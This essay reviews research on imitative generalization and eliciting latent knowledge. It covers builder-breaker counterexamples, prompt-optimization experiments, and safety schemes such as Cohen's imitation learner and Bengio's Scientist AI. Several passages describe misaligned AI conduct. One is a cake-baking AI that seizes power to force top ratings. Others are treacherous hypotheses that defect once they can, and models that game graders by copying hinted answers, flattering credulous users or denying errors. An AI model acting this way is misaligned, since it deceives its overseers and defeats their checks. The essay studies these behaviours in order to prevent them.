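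Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a situation where that training fails. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, but the model in it must give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works for AI of about human ability would fail soon afterwards, before anybody had time to replace it. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

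Training the reporter only on cases that people understand fails because the human simulator also does well on those cases. So the builder has people operate the vault and try to fool other people, and the operators label what really happened. The breaker answers that a powerful AI could exploit facts about transistors that no operator knows. The builder then trains AI assistants, by methods such as debate or amplification, to teach people those facts. The breaker replies that this could take far more computation than training the predictor. A future version of AlphaFold, for example, might take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

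The builder's next strategy, to "have humans adopt the optimal Bayes net", uses imitative generalization. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each. Christiano and colleagues use it as a simplified picture of both human and machine beliefs. The scheme works as before, except that a change to people's own Bayes net replaces Z. It searches for the change that lets a person with AI assistants make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

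People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the resulting videos. If the search takes no more compute than training the predictor, this avoids the objection about computation.

The breaker's counterexample is called ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that the search will add knowledge about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But in the worst case the best net "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes", and it is then unclear how people could use it to label anything except the video itself. The net might also keep the nodes but change what they mean, which Christiano and colleagues considered just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed.

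They thought this left the question open. They compared the problem to aliens giving people the code of the simulation those people live in. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves but only a few years to match its parts to familiar things, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But they had no description of how people would recognize the right match for any given net, and an ordinary search for a reporter might still produce a human simulator.

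They next tried to select reporters by how they compute. The simulator has to contain everything people believe, so a penalty on complexity can favour the translator when the predictor is small. But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the amount people believe is fixed, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They found a counterexample to that too, but couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training data would make it work.

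### Unsafe, uncompetitive or only unproven?

Under the rules of the game, the possibility of an ontology mismatch is enough to show that imitative generalization isn't guaranteed to work, whether or not the mismatch will happen. Christiano and colleagues thought a clean disagreement about physics, with people thinking in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms, was unlikely. They worried most about messy mismatches, where people might not recognize the AI's concepts as concepts at all, and noted that much of what happens inside large language models is still unrecognizable. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes such failures as situations that "may or may not come up in practice".

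The strength of the counterexample also depends on what D contains. In the vault example, the search looks for a net that predicts video, and D contains no answers about diamonds. In Barnes's example, D contains breed labels, so a Z without any notion of a husky would be useless for predicting them. Designers could add videos for which people are sure whether the diamond is there, but a net could fit all of these by letting "the diamond is there" mean "people watching would think so". Readers would reject that definition if it were written out, which is the advantage of a readable Z over the naive strategy, but they probably wouldn't find it if it were spread over millions of unfamiliar variables.

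The penalty for improbable changes gives only limited protection. Once D is large enough, a net that doesn't represent diamonds or robbers but predicts slightly better will score higher despite the penalty, like the rule about white pixels in the husky example. If designers reject all such nets, they keep one they can use and give up the small gain in prediction.

The counterexample describes a drawback of unknown size for those designers. The problem is dangerous for people who rely on a net they can't interpret, or who don't notice that familiar words have changed meaning.

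Commenters under *Prizes for ELK proposals* discussed a similar trade. One suggested rewarding the AI for using concepts compatible with human ones. Another replied that this would be uncompetitive, since the best predictor might be incomprehensible, but that it might work in practice if the loss in competitiveness were small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind. The Center wasn't looking for that kind of solution. A further comment proposed replacing the ontology mismatch objection with a simpler one, that learning to match human inference may be harder than learning the task directly. This objection would apply even if every concept matched, and it contradicts Christiano's hope that f would not be much harder to train than an ordinary network.

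*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification) also discusses competitiveness. Its author had expected a fundamental flaw in debate and amplification but found only that they might need a lot of computation. The post argues that a well-designed system would use enough computation to keep the reporter as sophisticated as the predictor, or would use debate to choose the vault's actions in the first place. Saving computation doesn't help the diamond's owner if the vault then loses the diamond. The post acknowledges that the extra computation could matter a great deal when companies are racing to build powerful AI.

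Ontology mismatch, which the post doesn't discuss, affects the case for the scheme. The builder turned to imitative generalization only to avoid the computation needed for assistants to explain everything. If that much computation were acceptable, people might not need to search for a net at all. But even unlimited computation wouldn't guarantee success, because the training data would still be finite and people might never work out everything the network had found.

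### The scheme's place in the larger plan

Christiano and colleagues kept the scheme in their outline of a fuller solution. Their example is an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which eventually seizes power and forces people to give its cakes top marks. Instead of training this agent, people would use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that let them bake equally good cakes.

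The best instructions might amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great", from which nobody could learn whether people will get hurt. Solving ELK would connect the simulation to concepts such as people being alive. People could then score possible futures, and designers could train a new AI on the scores. Christiano and colleagues believed that making this connection was much of the difficulty of the plan. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

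In a 2022 comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving argued that the scheme depends on the same step, because "something like ELK" has to work if safety margins can't cover the errors in people's simplified judgments of Z.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. *ELK prize results* describes one idea that starts from two situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is stolen in only one. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator gives different ones, so designers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

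The Center later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, an open problem it called central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. People estimating Prior(Z) need a similar rule for the claims in Z.

Christiano and colleagues gave only informal criteria for when a model knows something, such as that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model perform well. They didn't expect a formal definition until somebody solved the problem. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors have since stated ELK precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its goals and the facts of its environment affect one another.

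## Has anything like it been built and tested?

As of December 2026, no published experiment carries out the full scheme. Barnes's husky photo example was a thought experiment, and Christiano, Irving and the others who developed the idea worked on it mostly in theory. In June 2026, a commenter under *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* called imitative generalization "theoretically promising" but "underspecified", and knew of no empirical work on it.

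Some experiments come close because language models can now do two jobs that Christiano and Barnes expected to require people and specially trained networks. One model can read a text and answer questions as if the text were true, and another can suggest better texts. The researchers mostly wanted models that were more accurate or easier to interpret, so each experiment includes only some parts of the scheme.

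### What a test would need

A real test would search for a Z that people can read, choosing it by how well a person, or a model standing in for one, predicts the answers in D with its help. Z would also need a plausibility score that doesn't come from D, and the researchers would have to test the result on data from a different source.

To find out what the written form costs, researchers also need to train an ordinary network on the same D and compare the two.

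### How much accuracy does the written form cost?

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct comparison. Its system, BC-LLM, records what it learns as a short list of questions, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. A language model answers the questions for each case, and a simple formula combines the answers into a probability for each label. To improve the list, BC-LLM drops one question and asks the language model for replacements, showing it which phrases go with which labels in half of the data. It accepts or rejects a replacement based on how well the new list predicts the other half.

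They tested BC-LLM on photos of 200 bird species. They grouped the species into families and set 37 tasks, each to tell apart the species in one family. With 4 to 10 questions per task, BC-LLM got 68.0% of the photos right on average. Their ordinary network, a ResNet image classifier already trained on general photos, got 66.4% after they retrained its last layer on the birds. A version that chose from 312 features annotated by people got 65.8%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the three did about equally well.

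It is encouraging that a handful of readable questions could match a network, but the network was a weak baseline because, as Feng and colleagues noted, it easily overfitted the small bird datasets. The questions also relied on knowledge already in the language model's weights. For example, "Does this bird have a gray breast?" is useful only to a reader who can recognize a gray breast. In Christiano's scheme the reader is a person, so Z has to contain whatever people don't already know.

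Feng and colleagues also worked with a hospital that wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return soon after going home. The hospital's model, which used laboratory results and similar data, scored 0.60. This means that it gave a patient who came back a higher risk than one who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding four questions about the doctors' notes raised the score to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the interval around that score was 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement may be partly luck.

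Tests on language tasks usually compare optimizing a model's written instructions with adjusting its weights. *GEPA* (2025) introduced the instruction-writing method that Biddulph and Carroll later used. Its instructions scored higher than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did after 24,000 attempts at the tasks. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant that includes GEPA, reports an advantage of up to 20 percentage points, with up to 35 times fewer attempts, across six tasks. So in these tests, using written instructions did not reduce performance. GEPA's instructions are readable, and the method selects them by how well a model performs with them. But it does not score their plausibility, and the gains are on the tasks it wrote the instructions for.

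Biddulph and Carroll got a worse result with the same method. Their instructions did worse than reinforcement learning on two of three tasks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes similar disagreements elsewhere and proposes testing three explanations: instructions may need fewer attempts to improve, the model that writes them may get richer feedback than a score alone, and some behaviour may be easier to reach by changing weights than by changing text.

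These explanations imply different results for a very large D. An advantage in learning speed stops mattering once there is plenty of data, but a limit on what text can bring about remains. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons between fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights, and in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. In-context learning does better on some tasks with hidden regularities, but fine-tuning is stronger given enough data, and what a model can learn in context seems to depend on what its original training prepared it for. In the experiments so far, text has done best when there was little data and the reader already knew a lot. Christiano and Barnes were concerned with billions of examples and knowledge that the reader lacks, and nobody has measured the loss in that setting.

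### Losses that come from the search

Some accuracy is lost for a reason other than the limits of what words can express. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) introduced a learning method that uses a text in place of a network's weights. One language model reads the text and an input and makes a prediction. Another rewrites the text based on the errors. The text can start out as vague as "You are designed to do regression", and the rewriting model has to work out both the kind of rule and its details.

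Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, ran this method 15 times on data from a simple rule, y = 3x + 4 with some noise. The average squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. The bad runs happened because the method accepts every rewrite, so one bad rewrite can permanently replace a good rule. The limits of language don't explain them, since the rule can be written in half a line.

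Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep ten hypotheses at once. When the rewriting model proposes a change, their method usually rejects it if it makes the predictions worse, and the final answer combines the predictions of all ten. They tested it on seven small tasks, each with 100 training and 60 test examples. In one task the model saw four numbers and had to discover that the label depended on whether the sum of their digits was even. A single run of the older method averaged 87.2%, and the better of their two versions got 100%. On a quadratic curve the squared error fell from 74.77 to 3.10. Their method took about 15 times as long to run.

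The ten hypotheses are also a small working example of the posterior over Z that Christiano described, in which several explanations keep some probability. A person can read all ten and see which ones the data ruled out. But Zhang and colleagues did not train an ordinary network for comparison, and they drew the test data from the same source as the training data. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost by using written hypotheses, or how well the hypotheses predict data from a different source.

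A search can also make a prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%.

### Who judges whether a rule is plausible?

In none of these experiments did a person judge how plausible a text was in order to guide the search. BC-LLM and Zhang and colleagues' method take their prior from a language model, and they mostly do it without asking for a number. Both build on a procedure called Metropolis–Hastings, which moves from one hypothesis to another by proposing changes. In its simplest version, it accepts a move from Z to Z′ with probability r, or always if r is above 1, where

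r = [P(D | Z′) × Prior(Z′)] / [P(D | Z) × Prior(Z)] × q(Z) / q(Z′)

and q(Z) is the chance that the language model proposes Z. Suppose the model proposes each hypothesis exactly as often as its prior would suggest. Then q equals the prior, the priors cancel, and r is simply P(D | Z′) / P(D | Z). The prior still matters, because a hypothesis that is a thousand times less plausible comes up a thousand times less often. If two hypotheses fit D equally well, the procedure spends a thousand times longer on the more plausible one.

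This avoids the problem of attaching a probability to a long text, which people find hard. But a model that proposes ideas without seeing the data wastes most of its attempts. Feng and colleagues considered letting it see all the data first, but then r is always 1 and the procedure accepts every proposal, good or bad. As a compromise, they showed the model half the data and judged its proposals on the other half. The model's proposals, and the probabilities it attaches to them, therefore depend partly on D.

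Barnes and Christiano both suggested that people might help the search by writing hypotheses themselves. But how often people think of an idea is a poor measure of how plausible they find it. A search that relied on their suggestions would treat many sensible explanations as improbable because almost nobody thinks of them.

Feng and colleagues proved that, with enough data, BC-LLM settles on the questions that predict best even when the language model's prior is poor. This is a strength for their purposes but a warning for Christiano's, because the proof assumes that all the data come from one source, and "predict best" means best on that source. If every husky in D is on snow, "Does the image show snow?" may predict the label slightly better than any question about the dog. With enough photos, BC-LLM would then choose that question, as the search in the husky example chose the rule about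 white pixels.

The bird experiment also left out the knowledge that would count against a rule about snow. To see how well BC-LLM worked with little prior knowledge, Feng and colleagues didn't tell the language model that the labels were bird species. Someone who knows that a label names a breed of dog has a reason to distrust a rule about the background, which they wouldn't have if they knew the labels only as 1, 2 and 3.

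Zhang and colleagues used the prior even less. The language model wrote the ten starting hypotheses, but their method did not use the prior after that, because calculating the probability that a language model gives to a whole hypothesis is impractical. For labels, the method treats a correct prediction as having probability 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. By the end of a run, a rule that gets one more of the last 40 examples right than another rule has 19 times the weight. Two rules that get the same number right have the same weight, even if one is absurd.

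The closest thing to a human judgment of Z came at the end of the hospital experiment, when four clinicians rated each method's questions from 1 to 3 for how well they would predict a patient's return. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1. The clinicians recognized several of BC-LLM's questions as asking about real causes, such as substance dependence, which doctors often mention in notes but hospitals rarely record as data. These ratings did not influence the search. Human ratings usually don't influence the search in work on language models that propose scientific hypotheses, either. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), hypotheses in ordinary language are too ambiguous to grade easily, so researchers commonly ask people or another language model whether the finished hypotheses are valid.

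### Do written rules carry over to new questions?

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, ran the clearest test of written instructions on shifted data. They optimized instructions on an easy version of a task and then tested them on harder versions. In one task, for example, a model must work out the order of three objects from a list of clues, and the harder versions have five or seven. They also optimized instructions on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of arithmetic problems. They used one small language model to try out instructions during optimization and four other small models in the final tests, so both the questions and the model changed.

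The baseline was a plain, unoptimized request to reason step by step. Instructions from TextGrad, an existing optimizer, did worse than the baseline in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, better in 7 and equally well in 3. The largest differences included both drops and gains. On ordering puzzles with five objects, Phi-3.5 got 57.0% with the plain request and 46.1% with TextGrad's instructions. On a task that involved tracking seven objects as people swapped them, Llama-3.1 rose from 48.5% to 66.7%.

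Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to rules that fit a few training examples. Their illustration is an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables whenever a question mentions them, where a better instruction would be to list every item before counting. The tomato rule is readable and quite reasonable, so a person judging its plausibility might accept it.

They propose penalizing instructions for

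length × (1 − average scope),

where length is the number of tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, and scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant a rule is across the whole range of inputs. A text of 400 tokens with an average scope of 0.25 would have a penalty of 300, and one of the same length with a scope of 0.75 would have a penalty of 100. Nobody calculates this number in practice. A language model instead sorts each suggested change into general rules, fixes for single cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also checks each rewritten text for signs that its rules have become narrower.

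With this pressure towards short and general rules, the instructions beat the plain request in 21 of the 24 combinations, tied in 1 and lost in 2. The largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 percentage points. Of these searches, this one comes closest to having a working prior, and it did help under distribution shift. But a short, general rule can still be implausible. "Huskies are the pictures with white pixels at the bottom" is as short as a description of a wolf-like dog and applies to just as many photos, so the penalty would treat the two alike.

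Another approach is to plan for the shift. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) searches for instructions that do well on the worst of a range of possible data sources. Compared with an earlier method that chose instructions for their average performance, it raised accuracy from 67% to 80% on unscrambling words and from 62% to 74% on finding a word's second letter, tasks where the wording tends to change between validation and testing. This approach requires designers to guess in advance how D* might differ from D.

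Neither comparison includes a model whose weights were trained on the same examples, so the two don't show whether text handles a shift better than weights do. Feng and colleagues did include one, but they only tested how their models react to a bird species missing from the training data. No answer is correct in that case, so a good model should spread its probability over many. BC-LLM scored 0.865 on a measure of this spread, ahead of the other readable methods (0.626 to 0.842). The ordinary network scored 0.914, which makes it, if anything, slightly less overconfident than BC-LLM, though the intervals overlap here too.

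BC-LLM's questions would let a person reading the answers spot one odd input and step in. Given a photo of a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings, the language model answered a question about vibrant feathers with a probability of 0.5 and explained that the wings had no feathers.

Four of the experiments compare with the test as follows.

| Experiment | Readable Z | Chosen by a reader's predictions | Plausibility score | Shifted data | Compared with trained weights |
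|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, a list of questions | Yes, a language model and a formula | Partly, from a model that has seen half of D | Only birds with no correct answer | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, ten hypotheses | Yes, a language model | No, the prior only supplies starting points | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes, instructions | Yes, a language model | Partly, against long and narrow rules | Yes | No |
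| Biddulph and Carroll | Yes, instructions | By a score with deliberate flaws | No, but a model deletes bad instructions afterwards | No | Yes |

A small version of Barnes's husky example could fill all the columns. Researchers could collect photos in which each breed always appears against the same background, then search for written descriptions, using a language model that can see images as the reader. People would compare the plausibility of candidate descriptions during the search. The test photos would have the backgrounds switched, and an ordinary network trained on the same photos would be tested on them too. The experiment wouldn't address the hardest problems, because it doesn't need a Z that is too large to read. But it would show whether people's judgments of plausibility are good enough to reject a rule that fits the training photos by relying on the background.

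### Does the written form expose a bad rule?

Biddulph and Carroll's experiment is the most relevant here because they knew in advance what the bad rules were. They built three tasks whose scoring rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model scored by following the hint. In another, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and notes on past conversations showed which users trusted AI uncritically. The model scored by agreeing with those users and correcting the others. In the last, the model built chains of linked words and then criticized its own work, and it could score better by insisting that nothing was wrong.

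Biddulph and Carroll used both reinforcement learning and GEPA on each task, and compared models that cheated about equally often. When GEPA's instructions caused frequent cheating, the instructions described it in a significant majority of cases. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. The difference was clearest with the simulated users. GEPA's instructions sorted them into skeptics and believers and described how to answer each group, while the reasoning of the model trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned treating them differently. Biddulph and Carroll had picked tasks in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it in writing, which favours the instructions, but a rule learned in the weights is also hardest to detect in such tasks.

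A language model then deleted the bad instructions. The score used in training fell, but the model cheated less and did better at what the researchers wanted. Christiano's scheme is also meant to give up a little fit to D for a rule that people would endorse. However, it would apply people's judgment during the search, so the search could look for a good rule to replace the bad one, which deleting a rule afterwards doesn't do.

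The deletions didn't always work. According to *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, some harmless-looking sentences that remained still caused cheating. One told the model that it was a logic engine built to interact with a grading script, and the model then copied the hinted answer more often when the hint took the form of a fake grading script. Another asked for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Biddulph and Carroll thought that a person could probably still find such phrases by studying anything that looked odd.

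These leftovers worked because the reader was a language model with its own associations. A person who read that they were a logic engine wouldn't start copying answers from a script. In Christiano's scheme, f would learn not to either, as long as people label some of the cases where a person and f would react differently.

A readable text also doesn't show what the reader would do without it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before GEPA had changed anything, so the instructions didn't have to tell it to. The bad rule appeared only after Biddulph and Carroll rewrote the task to demand criticism. Charlie Steiner had a similar worry about facts stored in f. Whatever the reader brings to the task doesn't have to appear in Z, so anyone judging Z can miss it.

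Wahi draws a general distinction between reading an instruction and predicting its effects. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because it used vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system was no more precise at finding defects. Anyone could have read the prompt, but they would have needed a separate measure of success to see that it hadn't helped.

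Such exploits seem to be common. *PrefPO* finds that TextGrad's prompts are open to gaming the evaluation in 86% of cases, compared with 37% for the new optimizer it introduces. It also finds that existing optimizers can produce prompts that are 14.7 times as long as the original, or in which 34% of the content is repetition. A bad sentence is much easier to miss in a prompt that long.

Biddulph and Carroll shortened the instructions by automatically removing whatever didn't contribute to the score. In the instructions for the simulated users, this made the sorting of skeptics and believers even easier to see. It would also remove any true statement that matters only for new kinds of questions.

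Commenters on Biddulph and Carroll's post suggested training the cleaned-up instructions into a model's weights, which would save computation and be close to the last step of Christiano's scheme. They also suggested comparing the internal activations of a model trained with reinforcement learning to those of a model following GEPA's instructions. In the two tasks where the instructions fell short, the difference might show what the trained model had learned that the instructions left out.

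## How does it compare with other ways of keeping bad hypotheses from taking over?

Christiano's scheme depends on people reading a bad hypothesis and rejecting it as implausible. The danger is that a hypothesis will predict well until a wrong answer can do damage. Other researchers have tried to guard against this with much less human reading, by relying on agreement among hypotheses, a mathematical prior, or both.

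### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, and never stops training. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each with a prior probability. At every step either the program or the demonstrator chooses an action, and the program updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, using only the demonstrator's choices.

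Before each step, the program ranks the hypotheses by probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those above it, where α is a very small number that the designers set. The program's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the program hands the decision to the demonstrator.

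Suppose an honest hypothesis and a treacherous one have made the same predictions for a million actions. On the next request, the honest one gives probability 1 to the demonstrator refusing, and the treacherous one gives probability 1 to the demonstrator approving. The lowest probability that any hypothesis gives to each response is zero, so the program asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator refuses, and the treacherous hypothesis falls to probability zero. It could make the program ask for help, but it couldn't make the program act on its prediction as long as the honest hypothesis was still on the list.

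Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong. The program considered 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits. At one point, the leading hypotheses gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the program made it with the lowest of these, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program consulted the agent about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the program consulted the agent on roughly 4% of requests.

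The proofs need the true description of the demonstrator to be on the list. If its prior probability is w, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. In the travel example, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, that is less than one in 100 million if all the hypotheses start out equally probable. The program also asks less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

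|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

A further theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator making every decision, it is also unlikely with the program in charge. This assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chose it.

These limits are finite but enormous. In the travel example, the formula would allow the program to ask at every step for about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The theorem about disasters is even looser. Over 1,000 steps of the same example, it gives no guarantee about an event unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below one in a number with more than two quintillion digits. The simulation did far better than the proofs require, but it included no hypothesis that predicts well at first and goes badly wrong later.

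Cohen and colleagues admitted that the assumption about the list is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They also had no general advice on setting α, which has to be well below w. One list they suggested contains all sufficiently fast programs, with shorter ones more probable. If treacherous programs started 30 to 40 bits ahead on such a list, as Xu guessed for the universal prior, α would have to be below about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² just to keep the honest hypothesis in the leading group. The limit on the number of questions grows with the cube of 1/α.

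The suggested remedy is to let the demonstrator make every decision for an initial period. If half of the remaining hypotheses fail at each step, the probability of the true one rises very quickly. If its rivals agree with it almost everywhere, and each makes one mistake at a different time, its probability rises very slowly. Treacherous hypotheses are closer to the slow case, because they behave like the demonstrator until they have something to gain by behaving differently.

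An ordinary neural network has no comparable guarantee. Training produces a single function, with no ranked list of rivals and no limit on its total errors. Designers could train several networks from different random starting points and ask a person whenever the networks disagree, but networks trained in the same way tend to generalize similarly, so they might all share the same bad hypothesis. Another option is to train a network in many artificial worlds and reward it for abstaining when it is unsure. That would help if the network couldn't distinguish the real world from the artificial ones, but any network that can read the news could probably tell them apart.

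Unlike Christiano's scheme, the program only reproduces what the demonstrator would do, so it can't draw on D to answer questions that the demonstrator can't. But it could replace f if the demonstrator were a person who has Z*. Checking random samples of answers misses failures as rare as those in Kokotajlo's example, whereas this program would ask the person whenever its leading hypotheses disagreed. It would not catch a false claim in Z*, because the demonstrator would believe the claim.

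### Explicit theories with a mathematical prior

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" meant to explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. Its world model proposes theories, which are statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. Its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior probability.

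Like Z, the theories are readable by people, and each has to be plausible beforehand and fit the data. But people don't supply the prior, which favours theories that are short to write down, as in Solomonoff induction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the language to write them in is an important open question. People do contribute hypotheses. Because no search is sure to find every good theory, the plan is to include all existing scientific theories among the candidates.

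People don't have to apply the theories either. The inference machine learns to approximate what the theories imply by training largely on artificial examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. A lesson that no person could apply is useless in Christiano's scheme, because f only imitates people. The Scientist AI could use it, which should make the system more capable, but people would lose the check that comes from working out the answers themselves. Its quick answers would often be hard to interpret, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

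One troublesome hypothesis for Barnes is an instruction to copy a big neural network. A similar problem can arise here, because a theory could consist of the weights of a trained predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to choose such theories only as a last resort, since they are so long. But the penalty for length is fixed, so enough data can outweigh it, as in the husky example.

For safety, the plan relies mostly on averaging. A guardrail blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and theories with a tenth of the total weight predict certain harm. The estimate is then at least 10%, so the guardrail blocks the action even if every other theory predicts no harm. For a harmful action to get through, a treacherous theory would need more than 99% of the weight. A lead of 30 bits would give it that, since the honest theories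 would share about a billionth of the weight. Cohen's program, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, would still stop and ask. The drawback is that it asks whenever any leading hypothesis disagrees with the others, however improbable that hypothesis is.

Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons why such leads should not arise. Adding a hidden agenda to a theory makes it longer, and 10 extra bits divide its prior by 1,024. Planning a takeover also uses computation that a network of limited size needs to make accurate predictions. They added that the threat needs more research. The argument about length assumes that a malign theory is an honest theory with an agenda attached, but Christiano worried that the goal-directed reasoner could have the shorter description overall. The argument about computation is stronger, for much the same reason as nostalgebraist's objection to simulated universes.

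*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the plan into a formal safety argument. Software would first rewrite the training data so that most texts become records of who said what. The predictor would then have to estimate separately whether each claim is true, which is meant to keep it from just repeating what people believe. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, and a guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm.

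The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of some specified harm beyond a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. The chance is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The argument depends on whether both numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

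The case for a small R is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence fails completely for a treacherous predictor, because a single goal could produce all 10,000 errors. They reply that training contains no signal pointing towards such predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is a good reply to the worry that training would reward scheming, but it is weaker if a network's inductive bias happens to favour compact, goal-directed reasoners, since training could then produce them without rewarding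 scheming.

The theorem also measures danger by the predictions of the ideal Bayesian posterior. It protects against a predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the ideal posterior does, but not against an ideal posterior that gives the agent a lot of weight. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior would predict the relevant hazards. They argue that a broad prior should give little weight to mechanisms for complicated harm. Like Cohen and colleagues, they also assume that a correct hypothesis is among the candidates.

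The plan would be expensive. The predictor would have to be trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people and their goals. The software for rewriting the data exists only as a list of requirements. According to the 2025 plan, researchers had tried its methods for sampling theories only on short theories in narrow fields. In the short term, the plan is to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail, which would give weaker assurances.

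### Repairing the mathematical prior

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, written at least three years before Christiano's essay, Jessica Taylor considered whether an ideal posterior would be safe. Taylor, who had discussed the subject with Christiano, imagined people using an ideal predictor to predict what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. If the people will act on the prediction, agents elsewhere have a reason to influence it.

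Part of the problem, as Wyeth later described, is that Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account that its data go to a reasoner. Taylor suggested that an improved version might. It would treat itself as a physical object and base its predictions on what usually comes next for predictors that have received the same data. But a wealthy alien civilization could then build many predictors, feed them the data that people on Earth are likely to have, and follow it with a message of its choice. If there were 999 of these for every genuine one, the improved predictor would assign 99.9% probability to the aliens' message.

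Ruling out simulations would not help, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor called zoos. These would look like worlds where life had evolved naturally, but tiny machines would influence what the person in the room says.

One possible answer is to give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth should have more influence than a zoo. The designers would then need to know which parts of the universe matter before they had a working predictor to help them find out. If they overrated some worthless region of space, the aliens could give the zoos access to it. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about this approach. A commenter proposed leaving the weighting to an agent that has the right goals, but acknowledged that if the agent learned those goals by watching a person, the aliens could also corrupt its predictions of that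 person.

Taylor doubted that penalizing computation would remove the zoos. The penalty would count against hypotheses that model a galaxy to predict one person. But a hypothesis could include brief reasoning about how likely Earth is to be a zoo instead of simulating the aliens. The same commenter couldn't see how such a hypothesis would predict what message the aliens had chosen without simulating them, and the discussion didn't resolve this.

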